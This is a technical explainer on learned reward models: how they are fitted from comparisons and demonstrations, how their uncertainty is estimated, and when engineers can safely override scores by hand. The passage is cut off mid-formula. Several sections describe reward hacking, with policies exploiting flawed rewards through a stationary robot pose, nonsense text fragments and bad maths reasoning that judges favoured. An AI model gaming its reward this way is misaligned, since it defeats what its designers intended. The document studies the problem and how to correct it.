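# Inspecting and manually correcting learned reward models under uncertainty

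## Learned reward models and what it means to override one

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number, the reward, to a state, an action or a response. A second system, the policy, learns from these rewards to behave so that its total reward is high. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model that writes the answers, and the reward model scores each answer. In a walking robot, the policy sets the joint movements, and the reward model scores the robot's resulting positions.

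Learned reward models are used in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In the older form, a designer writes the reward as a formula, such as one point per metre walked. This breaks down where success is hard to put into a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and self-driving cars in busy cities as examples. A learned reward model is instead a function fitted to human judgements, and it usually has far too many parameters for anyone to check it by reading. An engineer who finds a score that looks wrong can collect more data and train the model again, or change the score by hand. Whether changing it by hand is wise depends a good deal on how the score came about.

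### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual raw material is a pair of answers to the same prompt, together with a person's choice between them. To turn such choices into scores, engineers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score and that only the gap between two scores matters for how often people prefer one answer to the other. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

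$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Suppose the model scores one answer 2 and another 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose the first answer.

Training adjusts the parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if she chose the second. In the second case, the training step also changes the two scores more, lowering the first and raising the second.

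For robots, people compare clips of movement, and the return replaces the score. The return is the sum of the rewards along the clip, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step. A preference for one clip is a single judgment on perhaps dozens of states, and the fitting procedure has to estimate which of them account for it. The reward of any one state is therefore inferred, often rather indirectly.

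### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of someone doing the task well, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the traditional objective as

$$\max_{R}\,\min_{\pi}\;\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[R(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(s,a)]\bigr),$$

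where $\pi_E$ is the expert's behaviour and $\pi$ any other policy. For a given guess at the reward $R$, the inner step finds the policy that earns the most under it. The outer step then picks the $R$ under which the expert compares best with that strongest rival. Every new guess at $R$ calls for another round of policy training.

Malomgré and Simoens object to this coupling. They propose fitting the score directly to expert data, without involving a policy, so that people can inspect and edit the reward model before any policy trains on it. Their paper includes no experiments, but separating the reward model from the policy makes manual correction much easier to think about.

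Learning from demonstrations also has limitations, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. It requires someone who can do the task well, it has difficulty producing better performance than the demonstrator's, and people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. They add that demonstrations generally do not uniquely determine the reward, a serious problem discussed separately below.

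### Training the policy, and reward hacking

A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a generic procedure in which engineers sample the policy's behaviour, ask people about the samples, refit the reward model to the answers, train the policy on the refitted reward, and repeat.

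The data test whether the reward model ranks pairs of behaviours correctly, but policy training tries to increase the scores themselves. A model can rank nearly every pair in its test set correctly and still give far too high a score to a few behaviours the test set doesn't cover. Policy training searches for high scores, so it is quite likely to find those behaviours.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designers wanted. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) gives a simple example. Engineers train a reward model on demonstrations of walking, and the model also happens to reward some unusual stationary pose highly. The demonstrations never contain the pose, so nothing in them lowers its reward. To use invented numbers, if walking earns 0.8 per step and the pose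 earns 0.9, then over 1,000 steps without discounting, a flawless walk earns 800 and holding the pose earns 900, so the policy learns to hold the pose.

The robot is an illustration, not something the two researchers observed. But they do report that in earlier experiments, the same type of reward model gave high rewards to states unlike the expert's, which is the precondition for this problem. Hand-written rewards fail in similar ways. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

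### Why the scores are uncertain

Training data are small next to the range of things a policy can do. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) fitted ten reward models to the same 50,000 or so preference pairs with the same settings, then scored the same answers with all ten. The scores differed widely on a correct answer to a question about who created Superman. Across four benchmark sets, the variance of the scores ran from about 3 to 14, with a median above 3 in every set. A variance of 3 is a standard deviation of nearly two points, and in the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of two points turns an even choice into an 88 per cent preference. The gap between the better and the worse answer also varied from model to model, so different zero points don't fully explain the disagreement.

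The design is weaker than "ten models" suggests, because the ten were small linear output layers on one shared, frozen language model and trained for only half a pass through the data. Some of the spread may therefore come from stopping early, and fully separate models could well disagree more. Still, an engineer might have ended up with any one of those ten sets of scores.

These errors carry over to policies trained on the reward model. In a toy simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, a policy chose among three options using noisy reward estimates. It did worse than random choice in 39 per cent of 1,000 draws. When the policy also accounted for how noisy each estimate was, the figure fell to 0.15 per cent.

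*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further problems with the human judgements: mistakes, standards that drift over time, questions with no single correct preference (one user wants a detailed answer and another finds it too long), and a tendency to prefer fluent wrong answers. Because this last problem is a bias rather than random noise, more comparisons from the same people would make the model more certain without correcting the error.

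Both kinds of uncertainty can be represented by the posterior, the probability distribution over possible reward functions given the data. Each function's posterior probability is proportional to how plausible it was beforehand multiplied by how well it predicts the observed choices. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) contrasts ordinary reward models, which keep a single estimate of their weights, with Bayesian ones, which keep a posterior over them. For large networks, engineers can only approximate the posterior, for example by training several models and looking at how much they differ.

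Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the reward function itself, which more data could reduce. Label noise, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness left in people's choices even if the reward function were known exactly. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, splits the variance of a predicted choice $Y$ accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta]\bigr)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid\theta]\bigr)}_{\text{label noise}},$$

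where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the reward function. Take two reward functions that the data leave equally plausible. If one predicts a 90 per cent chance that people prefer the first answer and the other predicts 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the noise part 0.09. If both functions predict 50 per cent, the average is the same, but the epistemic part is zero and the noise part 0.25. In the first case more comparisons would settle the matter. In the second, people really are split, and an engineer who picks a winner by hand is taking sides.

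The split depends on whether the reward is assumed to be fixed or random. *RewardUQ* treats it as a fixed number and attributes all the randomness to the choice. Some researchers let the reward be random, in which case part of the spread in the scores is noise that more data won't remove.

### Rewards the data cannot tell apart

Even unlimited, perfectly clean data of one kind can fail to determine the reward function, because many different reward functions explain the same data equally well. This problem is called non-identifiability.

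The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 predict exactly the same choices as scores of 2 and 1. But if an engineer sets the better answer's score to 0, it drops by 12 points in one model and 2 in the other, even though both models predicted the same choices before the edit. Setting a reward to 0 therefore means little unless one knows where 0 falls among the model's other scores. *RewardUQ* recommends an extra training term that keeps scores centred on zero, because models that differ only by a constant would otherwise appear to disagree.

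Demonstrations are compatible with a wider range of reward functions. For example, potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. In the discounted sum of rewards along a path of $H$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total changes by $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is zero at the final state, this change is the same for every path from a given start, so the best behaviour stays the same.

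*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) sorts sources of reward data by which changes to the reward function leave the data the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers demonstrators who choose better actions more often but not always. It shows that two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in such demonstrators if and only if they differ by potential shaping and by a reshuffling of reward among possible next states that keeps the expected reward of each action the same. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that an algorithm that sees only the behaviour cannot choose between two such functions. More recordings of the same behaviour in the same surroundings do not help.

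Shaping can mislead someone who corrects scores by hand. In an invented example, a robot can reach its goal through room B, for a total reward of 1, or through room C, for a total of 2. With no discounting, a learned reward that contains shaping with $\Phi(B)=5$ gives 5 for entering B and −4 for going on from B to the goal. The total is still 1, so the robot goes through C. An inspector notices the −4 for reaching the goal, finds it absurd, and changes it to 1. The route through B is now worth 6, and the policy switches to that worse route. The −4 had offset the shaping reward for entering B, which she could not see by examining that step alone.

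### Corrections, overrides and where to make them

A correction is any deliberate human change to the rewards that a learned model assigns. An override is a correction that sets a reward to a fixed value regardless of the training data. Adding fifty new comparisons in which people reject the motionless robot is a correction but not an override, because the score still depends on the data. Setting the reward for that pose directly to zero is an override.

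Some corrections add a new requirement rather than fix an error. Malomgré and Simoens note in their work on patching that an operator may introduce a requirement that the demonstrations never expressed, such as keeping to the right in a corridor. In that case, the reward model may have learned its data perfectly well.

Engineers can intervene in four places.

| Where | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
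|---|---|---|
| The data | The comparisons or demonstrations and, after retraining, potentially every score | The learning procedure, which still derives scores from evidence |
| The model's output | The number that reaches the policy, either everywhere or near chosen points | The model's weights and its training data |
| The model's weights | The learned parameters and every score that depends on them | The training data |
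| A check outside the model | The reward or the permitted actions whenever a rule applies | The whole reward model |

The places differ mainly in how far a change can spread. New data and weight edits can both change scores that nobody meant to change. In their earlier proposal, Malomgré and Simoens warn that changing the weights of a deep model risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it had learned before. A local patch on the output lowers the reward near a chosen point without changing the learned weights, though its reach still depends on what counts as near in the model. An outside check is simplest when its rule takes little compute to evaluate, but it has to run at every step.

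An advantage of changing a reward model by hand is that someone can identify, date and undo the change. In the patching method, each patch is a separate record that lists its location, width, strength and source. Deleting the record also removes the patch's effect on the reward. An engineer can't undo the effect of one mistaken comparison among 50,000 in this way, because training has spread its influence through the weights.

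However, a manual change replaces evidence with one person's judgement. Annotators' random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but an error in a single override does not. The person's judgement may also be mistaken. In their main benchmark, Malomgré and Simoens lowered rewards for highly scored states outside the range of the demonstrations, but they concede that such states are not necessarily unsafe and that their scores are not necessarily wrong. The policy will then optimise the overridden reward, including any errors in it, as hard as it did the old one.

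Where the posterior is wide, the data provide little evidence, so the engineer's override contradicts almost nothing, but she also has little to confirm her choice. Where it is narrow, the override contradicts a good deal of evidence. She may still be right, for instance if the annotators all tended to favor fluent wrong answers, but she needs grounds from outside the reward model, because a bias shared by all the data does not show up in the model's own uncertainty.

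## Reading the distribution over rewards

Before overriding a score, an engineer needs to know how wide the posterior is around it. In practice she works with an approximation, which may be a set of sampled reward functions, a normal distribution, or several reward models trained separately on the same data. These approximations differ greatly in how much compute they need, and any of them can be too narrow.

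### Obtaining the distribution

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their method needs a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before anyone has seen a demonstration. It also needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of the demonstrated actions if the demonstrator were pursuing that reward. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the likelihood of action $a$ in state $s$ as

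$$P(a \mid s,R)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\,Q_R(s,b))},$$

where $Q_R(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then carrying on as the demonstrator would. The number $\beta$ expresses confidence in the demonstrator. If two actions have returns of 2 and 1, a demonstrator with $\beta=1$ picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and one with $\beta=5$ picks it 99 per cent of the time.

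Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior up to a constant, and computing that constant requires a sum over every possible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir avoided the sum with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through reward functions on a grid. At each step the algorithm proposes a neighbouring reward function and compares its posterior probability with that of the current one, where the constant cancels. The algorithm always moves if the neighbour is more probable, and sometimes moves if it is less probable. Over a long run, it visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited functions serve as samples from the posterior.

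Like traditional inverse reinforcement learning, the walk requires another round of policy training for every new reward function. Chan and van der Schaar point out that with deep networks one round can take hours, and the walk needs thousands of rounds. The original method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-made features and that there are finitely many states. Its guarantee on how long the walk must run weakens with the square of the number of states. A walk that stops too early may miss some plausible reward functions, and its samples will then look closer together than they should.

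Comparisons take less computation than demonstrations here because the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on the summed rewards of the two clips. The algorithm can therefore test a new reward function without training a policy.

Variational inference replaces the walk with a fitting problem. The engineer picks a simple family of distributions, usually bell curves, and adjusts the member $q$ to make

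$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid R)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(R)\,\|\,p(R))$$

as large as possible. The left-hand term is high when reward functions drawn from $q$ explain the data $\mathcal{D}$ well. The right-hand term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. In Chan and van der Schaar's version, a neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state, while a single policy network trains alongside it. This saves a factor of roughly the number of samples that a random walk would have needed. But strictly speaking each reward function has its own $Q$ values, and the two researchers concede that using one policy for the whole distribution is "theoretically suspect".

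Ensembles are the usual choice for language models. *RewardUQ* tested ensembles of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model and ensembles of 8 low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the whole model. It also tested dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network at each pass. Training compute grows with the number of members, though small output networks need little. Each member is a single best fit from a different starting point, so the members may not spread out as posterior samples would. They also tend to share the same pretrained model and training comparisons.

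### Mean, spread and low end

Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer has five posterior samples, each a complete reward function, and uses them to score two behaviours.

| Behaviour | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 8 | 10 | −8 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

A policy trained on the mean will prefer B. Four samples score B between 8 and 10 and one scores it at −8, so none is near the mean of 5.6.

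Comparing the behaviours within each column helps because the samples may have different zero points. B leads A by 5, 4, 3 and 4 points in the first four samples and trails by 13 in the fifth. If sample 5 differed from the others only in having a lower zero point, A's reward would have dropped too.

Value at risk is the reward at a chosen low quantile of the posterior. At the 20 per cent level, the worst of five samples, it is 4 for A and −8 for B. At 40 per cent, the second-worst sample, it is 5 for A and 8 for B, so the choice of level can hide B's worst case. Conditional value at risk averages the rewards from the quantile down. At 40 per cent it is 4.5 for A and 0 for B, because the average still includes B's −8.

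There are ways to fold the low end into a single training reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the cautious reward

$$\tilde r=-\tau\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the posterior. Large values of $\tau$ give the plain mean, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the result approaches the lowest sample. For a bell-shaped posterior the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$, which is the penalty many engineers already use. B is not bell-shaped. With $\tau=1$ the exact formula gives B about −6.4, but the shortcut gives −23.6, far below anything in the samples. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure for a ten-member ensemble in which two members flag a response that the other eight like. They suggest conditional value at risk where a posterior has heavy tails.

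Five samples are also very few. According to Hahami and colleagues, a variance estimated from five samples has a relative error of about 71 per cent. If reward functions that penalize B make up 20 per cent of the posterior, five independent samples will miss all of them about a third of the time. An engineer needs 59 samples for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one reward function from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the posterior.

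However, if the posterior is right and the scores measure what matters, B is better on average, and a designer who always chooses by the low end of the distribution will give up good behaviours just because the data never covered them.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) tests a reading rule of this kind on a simulated ground robot. A person drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. The reward was a weighted sum over grass, mud and asphalt, and each weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, giving 64 possible reward functions. For each weight, the researchers computed the normalised entropy of its posterior, which is 0 if one value is certain and 1 if all values are equally likely. If the entropy is above a threshold, the rule picks the lowest allowed weight, and if it is below, the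 rule picks the posterior mean. The result is a single reward function, fixed before deployment, partly for traceability.

A standard method without a posterior left the weight for mud at its starting value of zero and gave grass a weight of −0.30, so the robot preferred mud to grass. On three test routes, it spent 31, 17 and 90 per cent of its time in mud. With the Bayesian method and a uniform prior, it spent 21, 0 and 0 per cent of its time in mud, although its path on the second route was 63 per cent longer.

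However, the robot never used the cautious half of the rule in these runs, because the entropy for mud was 0.981, just below the threshold of 0.99. It used the posterior mean of −0.69 instead. With no data on mud, that mean came mostly from the prior, and the four allowed values average −0.5. The robot therefore kept out of the mud largely because the designers had chosen a range of weights that leaned negative.

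### Correlation between weights

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the spread of each weight on its own can be misleading. Suppose forward speed and arm swing always rise together in a robot's demonstrations. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but barely constrain how that sum is split between them. Say each weight has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.99. When both features rise by one unit, the standard deviation of the change in reward is only 0.28, because an error in one weight offsets the error in the other. When speed rises by one unit and arm swing falls by one, the standard deviation is 4.0.

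Resetting the arm-swing weight changes the score of ordinary walking, which the data had already determined. An engineer who looks only at the separate weights may think she can reset this one freely, because both have wide ranges.

Many variational methods use a mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent. In this example, the best mean-field fit shrinks each weight's standard deviation to 0.28 and gives both combinations a standard deviation of 0.40. This slightly overstates the uncertainty about ordinary walking and understates the uncertainty about the unfamiliar gait tenfold. Training a policy to maximize reward tends to push it toward such unfamiliar combinations of features.

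### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the reward behind an already trained language model. They tracked a reward posterior as data came in and then trained policies on it. They knew the true reward because they had defined it as the negative of an existing classifier's toxicity score.

The experiment used six language models with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers trained an "expert" version to avoid toxic text. They then gave the expert and the original model the same prompts and treated the expert's continuation, about 20 tokens long, as the preferred one. The learned reward was linear, $R_\theta(o)=\theta^\top\phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is the average of the language model's internal states over the text $o$. The researchers froze these features and fitted a mean-field Gaussian posterior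 over only the weights $\theta$, using variational inference with the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

The researchers split the pairs into five equal rounds, and the posterior from each round served as the prior for the next. They followed two measures of width. The log-determinant of the covariance matrix measures the volume of the posterior, and for a mean-field posterior it is simply the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. A fall in this number is called posterior contraction. The mutual information between the weights and a predicted label is

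$$I=H\bigl[\mathbb{E}_\theta\,p(y\mid\theta)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_\theta\,H\bigl[p(y\mid\theta)\bigr],$$

where $H$ is entropy. It is high when individual reward functions make confident predictions that contradict each other, and it is therefore an entropy version of the epistemic part of the variance.

For the largest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant fell in every round. Mutual information also fell, while accuracy and calibration improved. The median entropy of the pairwise predictions fell from about 0.2 in the first round to nearly zero by the third. For single texts, entropy stayed high, at roughly 0.6, and mutual information was low. The researchers attributed this to ambiguity in the texts themselves.

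Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and its distance from the training data, which they take as evidence that the variance reliably flags unfamiliar inputs. But much of the correlation probably follows from how the variance is calculated. With a linear reward and a mean-field posterior, the variance of a score is $\sum_i\sigma_i^2\phi_i(o)^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of weight $i$. They had rescaled the features to have mean zero on the training data, so this sum grows as a text moves away from that data, whatever the weights are. The variance can therefore pick out unfamiliar texts, but the correlation is no evidence that the scores of familiar texts are right.

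The policy results are more relevant to correction. The researchers used the posterior mean after each round as the reward for training the original Llama model. The policy trained on the first round's mean hacked the reward by avoiding toxic words with fragments such as "Edit. And" and "Mcument?)", and it ended up with worse toxicity than the later policies. With the means from rounds two to five, the text was fluent and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. The printed samples cover only two prompts per round, and one from the fourth round still contains swearing.

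By round five the model had been trained on five times as many pairs, which narrowed the posterior but also made its mean more accurate. Policy training used only the mean, so the more accurate mean may explain why the hacking stopped, and the experiment can't show whether the width of the posterior mattered. A fair test would train policies on equally narrow posteriors, some with accurate means and some with inaccurate ones. The result still gives engineers a practical reason to delay policy training while the posterior is changing quickly between rounds.

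The log-determinant can also fall when uncertainty in one direction hasn't decreased. If the variance halves for 999 out of 1,000 weights and stays the same for the last one, the log-determinant drops by 692, but the policy can still exploit that last weight. The largest remaining variance is therefore worth checking alongside the log-determinant.

### Narrow posteriors around wrong rewards

Contraction of the posterior shows that the data have ruled out many of the candidate reward functions, but not that the candidates included a correct one. As data accumulate, a posterior generally concentrates on the candidates whose predictions come closest to the data, even if none of them is correct.

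The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* makes this easy to see. The method places a bell curve over the weights of a single linear output layer. For an answer with features $z$, it computes the uncertainty as

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum (z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top,$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the preferred and the rejected answer in each training pair, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. Each pair adds a term to $H$ that can only lower $u$ or leave it the same. Swapping $z^+$ and $z^-$ doesn't change the term. An annotator could reverse every label in the dataset, and the model would learn to prefer the worse answers with exactly the same stated uncertainty. The full version of the method also weights each pair by how close the model's prediction is to even. The *RewardUQ* experiments leave the weights out to save computation.

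A wrong likelihood has similar effects. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the Bayesian method accepts any model of how the expert chooses actions, and that each model produces a different likelihood. The same recordings can therefore produce different posteriors. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person on a grid who plans at most four steps ahead, so she walks to a small nearby reward and misses a larger one beyond that range. An algorithm that assumes she has no such limit infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one. More recordings of the same person would narrow the posterior around that mistake. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong type of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

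In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive the general result that very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their mathematical analysis does not show how often real demonstrators cause errors that large.

Ensembles avoid some of these approximations but can share errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the error of ensemble member $j$ on an answer as $e_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all members and $u_j$ is peculiar to one. For $J$ members with independent errors $u_j$,

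$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j),$$

where $\bar e$ is the error of the average score and $D$ is the disagreement, the variance of the scores across members. The common error appears only in the left-hand equation. Take two invented ensembles of ten. In one, the common error has variance 4 and the individual errors variance 1, so disagreement is 0.9 and the average score has an error variance of 4.1. In the other, there is no common error and the individual errors have variance 9. Its disagreement is 8.1, nine times as high, but the error variance of its average is only 0.9.

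An engineer can't detect the ensemble members' common error by analyzing their scores alone, and needs a check from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary pattern of quality differences between answers to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error. All the scores stay the same, so an engineer can't use them to tell the two situations apart.

Selecting for high scores makes the problem worse. Afrin and Shihab consider a search that draws $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. They bound the expected overstatement by $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ plus a constant for the prompt, where $v$ measures the spread of the average's error. With 100 answers and normally distributed errors, the square-root term is about 6.1 for the ensemble whose members share an error and 2.9 for the ensemble whose members disagree.

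*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of a shared error. A language model was trained on mathematics problems, with an ensemble of models judging its solutions. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because the model had learned patterns of bad reasoning that most of the judges rated highly. Training against a single judge had collapsed in the same way, and the ensemble mainly made the reward curve smoother.

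### How well calibrated the uncertainty is

A reward model is well calibrated if, among the pairs for which it predicts an 80 per cent preference, people choose the favoured answer about 80 per cent of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and observed shares. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian linear head, using up to 273,000 preference pairs for training and a separate benchmark for evaluation. The calibration error was mostly below 0.10, or ten percentage points. No method was best throughout, and starting from a language model that had already been trained as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

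These figures are respectable but cover less than an engineer would like. The researchers selected settings that passed a calibration threshold on validation data, so careless settings could do worse. Their measure for upper and lower bounds penalises only intervals that miss, so a uselessly wide interval passes. They also didn't train any policies on the reward models, so the results don't cover the unusual answers that optimisation finds. Calibration on pairs is also weaker evidence about a single answer's score, which is what an override changes. Bou and colleagues found that their pairwise predictions were consistently better calibrated than their single-text predictions.

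Process reward models can be checked more directly because they score an unfinished solution by the probability that it will end in a correct answer. Researchers can generate many continuations and compare the score with the fraction that succeed. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf process reward models consistently overestimated success, especially when a weaker language model was writing the solution. Fine-tuning on calibration data removed most of the bias.

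Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two sources of this error. If $q^{\pi_1}$ is the true success rate of the policy that produced the training data and $q^{\pi_2}$ that of the policy now in use, then

$$r-q^{\pi_2}=(r-q^{\pi_1})+(q^{\pi_1}-q^{\pi_2}).$$

On familiar problems with an unchanged policy, the errors centred on zero. They were substantially larger on geometry problems held out of training. When a weaker policy wrote the continuations, the scores were too high on average, even on a familiar type of problem. This bias is partly specific to process rewards, which are defined relative to a policy. But policy training changes the answers that any reward model has to score, so a calibration test done before training can go out of date.

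Qiao and colleagues also give ensemble members unequal weights. A small network learns to put more weight on members that better predict held-out results for similar inputs, and a second step shifts weight towards the lower scores. The held-out comparison is useful for a case like behaviour B. If the reward function that gave the −8 predicts held-out data as well as the other four, the engineer should take its score seriously. If it predicts badly, the engineer can set it aside and use the mean of the other four, which is 9.

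Evidence that uncertainty predicts errors is weaker. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Choosing new comparisons by how much the ensemble's members disagreed did no better than choosing them at random.

### A reading procedure

An engineer can start with the behaviours that the current policy produces often or that receive unusually high rewards, since errors there do the most damage. For each one, she picks a familiar reference behaviour and computes the difference in reward between the two within each posterior sample. She looks at the individual differences before averaging them, so she doesn't miss a split like B's, and checks whether an outlying sample fits held-out data.

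Next she separates ignorance from real disagreement among people. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the five samples above give an average probability of 78 per cent that people prefer B to A. The epistemic part of the variance is about 0.15 and the noise part is about 0.02, so more comparisons should settle the question.

Then she needs an outside check, such as fresh human judgements or, for mathematics and code, a program that verifies the answer. One noisy check cannot measure the shared error, because its noise looks just like an error common to all the members. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks with independent errors are enough, and recommend checks of different kinds.

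| Differences across samples | Outside check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Close together | Agrees | Trust the score for similar behaviours, until the policy or the data change |
| Close together | Disagrees | Examine the score for correction |
| Far apart, with opposite predictions | Not yet available | Query: collect comparisons on this behaviour |
| Near zero in every sample | People are divided | Decide openly what the reward should favour, or leave the score alone |

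The engineer should use some of the outside checks on randomly chosen behaviours with high rewards and little disagreement, because a shared error would show up only there. If 59 random checks turn up no errors, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such behaviours are wrongly scored. This applies only to the group she sampled from, so the approval record should include how much of the policy's behaviour that group covers.

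Behaviour B belongs in the third row. The useful comparisons to ask about are those on which the sampled reward functions differ most, such as B against A or B against doing nothing. If training can't wait for the answers, using a low-end value for B is defensible for now. Fixing B's score permanently at −8 would be premature, because four of the five reward functions that fit the data give it 8 or higher.

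## Finding out why a score is high or low

When an outside check contradicts a score, the engineer knows that the score is wrong but not what produced it. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to a long medical answer that states the wrong dose. The engineer could lower that answer's score. But if the model rewards length, the policy will soon write another long answer with a wrong dose that scores just as high. If the model also scores right and wrong doses the same, removing the reward for length won't fix the doses either.

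Methods for finding the cause of a high or low score range from reading a few dozen answers to running half an hour of computation on a single pair. Those that take less effort or computation mostly suggest causes, which still need to be tested by changing the input and scoring it again.

### Reading the highest-scored answers

The simplest method is to sort the policy's recent answers by reward and read the ones at the top. It helps to sort by how far each answer scores above the average for its prompt. The training comparisons determine only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so a list sorted by raw score may just show which prompts have a high baseline. The engineer should also read answers that people liked but the model scored low, since those errors never appear at the top.

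Reading the top-scoring answers is enough to catch crude failures, such as the broken fragments that one of Bou and colleagues' policies produced. In subtler cases the inspector has to guess what those answers have in common, and plausible guesses are often wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such guesses on three open reward models. It showed GPT-4o pairs of answers and asked which behaviours explained the higher score. It then added each behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removed it from the higher-scored one. An explanation passed if the score rose after the addition and fell after the removal.

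Only 35 to 38 per cent of GPT-4o's explanations passed, compared with a 25 per cent chance of calling two coin flips correctly. He and colleagues also trained models to prefer explanations that passed to ones that failed. The best of these models reached 48 per cent, so more than half of its explanations were still wrong or at least unconfirmed.

### Changing one attribute at a time

An engineer testing a guess such as "this model rewards a positive tone" can easily mislead herself by comparing the average scores of positive and negative answers. If the negative answers in her data contain more typos, the comparison mixes the effect of tone with the effect of typos.

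A language model can rewrite each answer to change only its tone, but rewriting brings in changes of its own. Say a reward model ignores tone and gives 0.4 points for clean spelling, and a negative film review with typos scores 2.0. The rewriting model makes the review positive and also fixes the typos, so the new version scores 2.4, and tone appears to be worth 0.4 points. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. They turn the positive version back into a negative one and compare the two rewrites:

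$$\delta = R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)),$$

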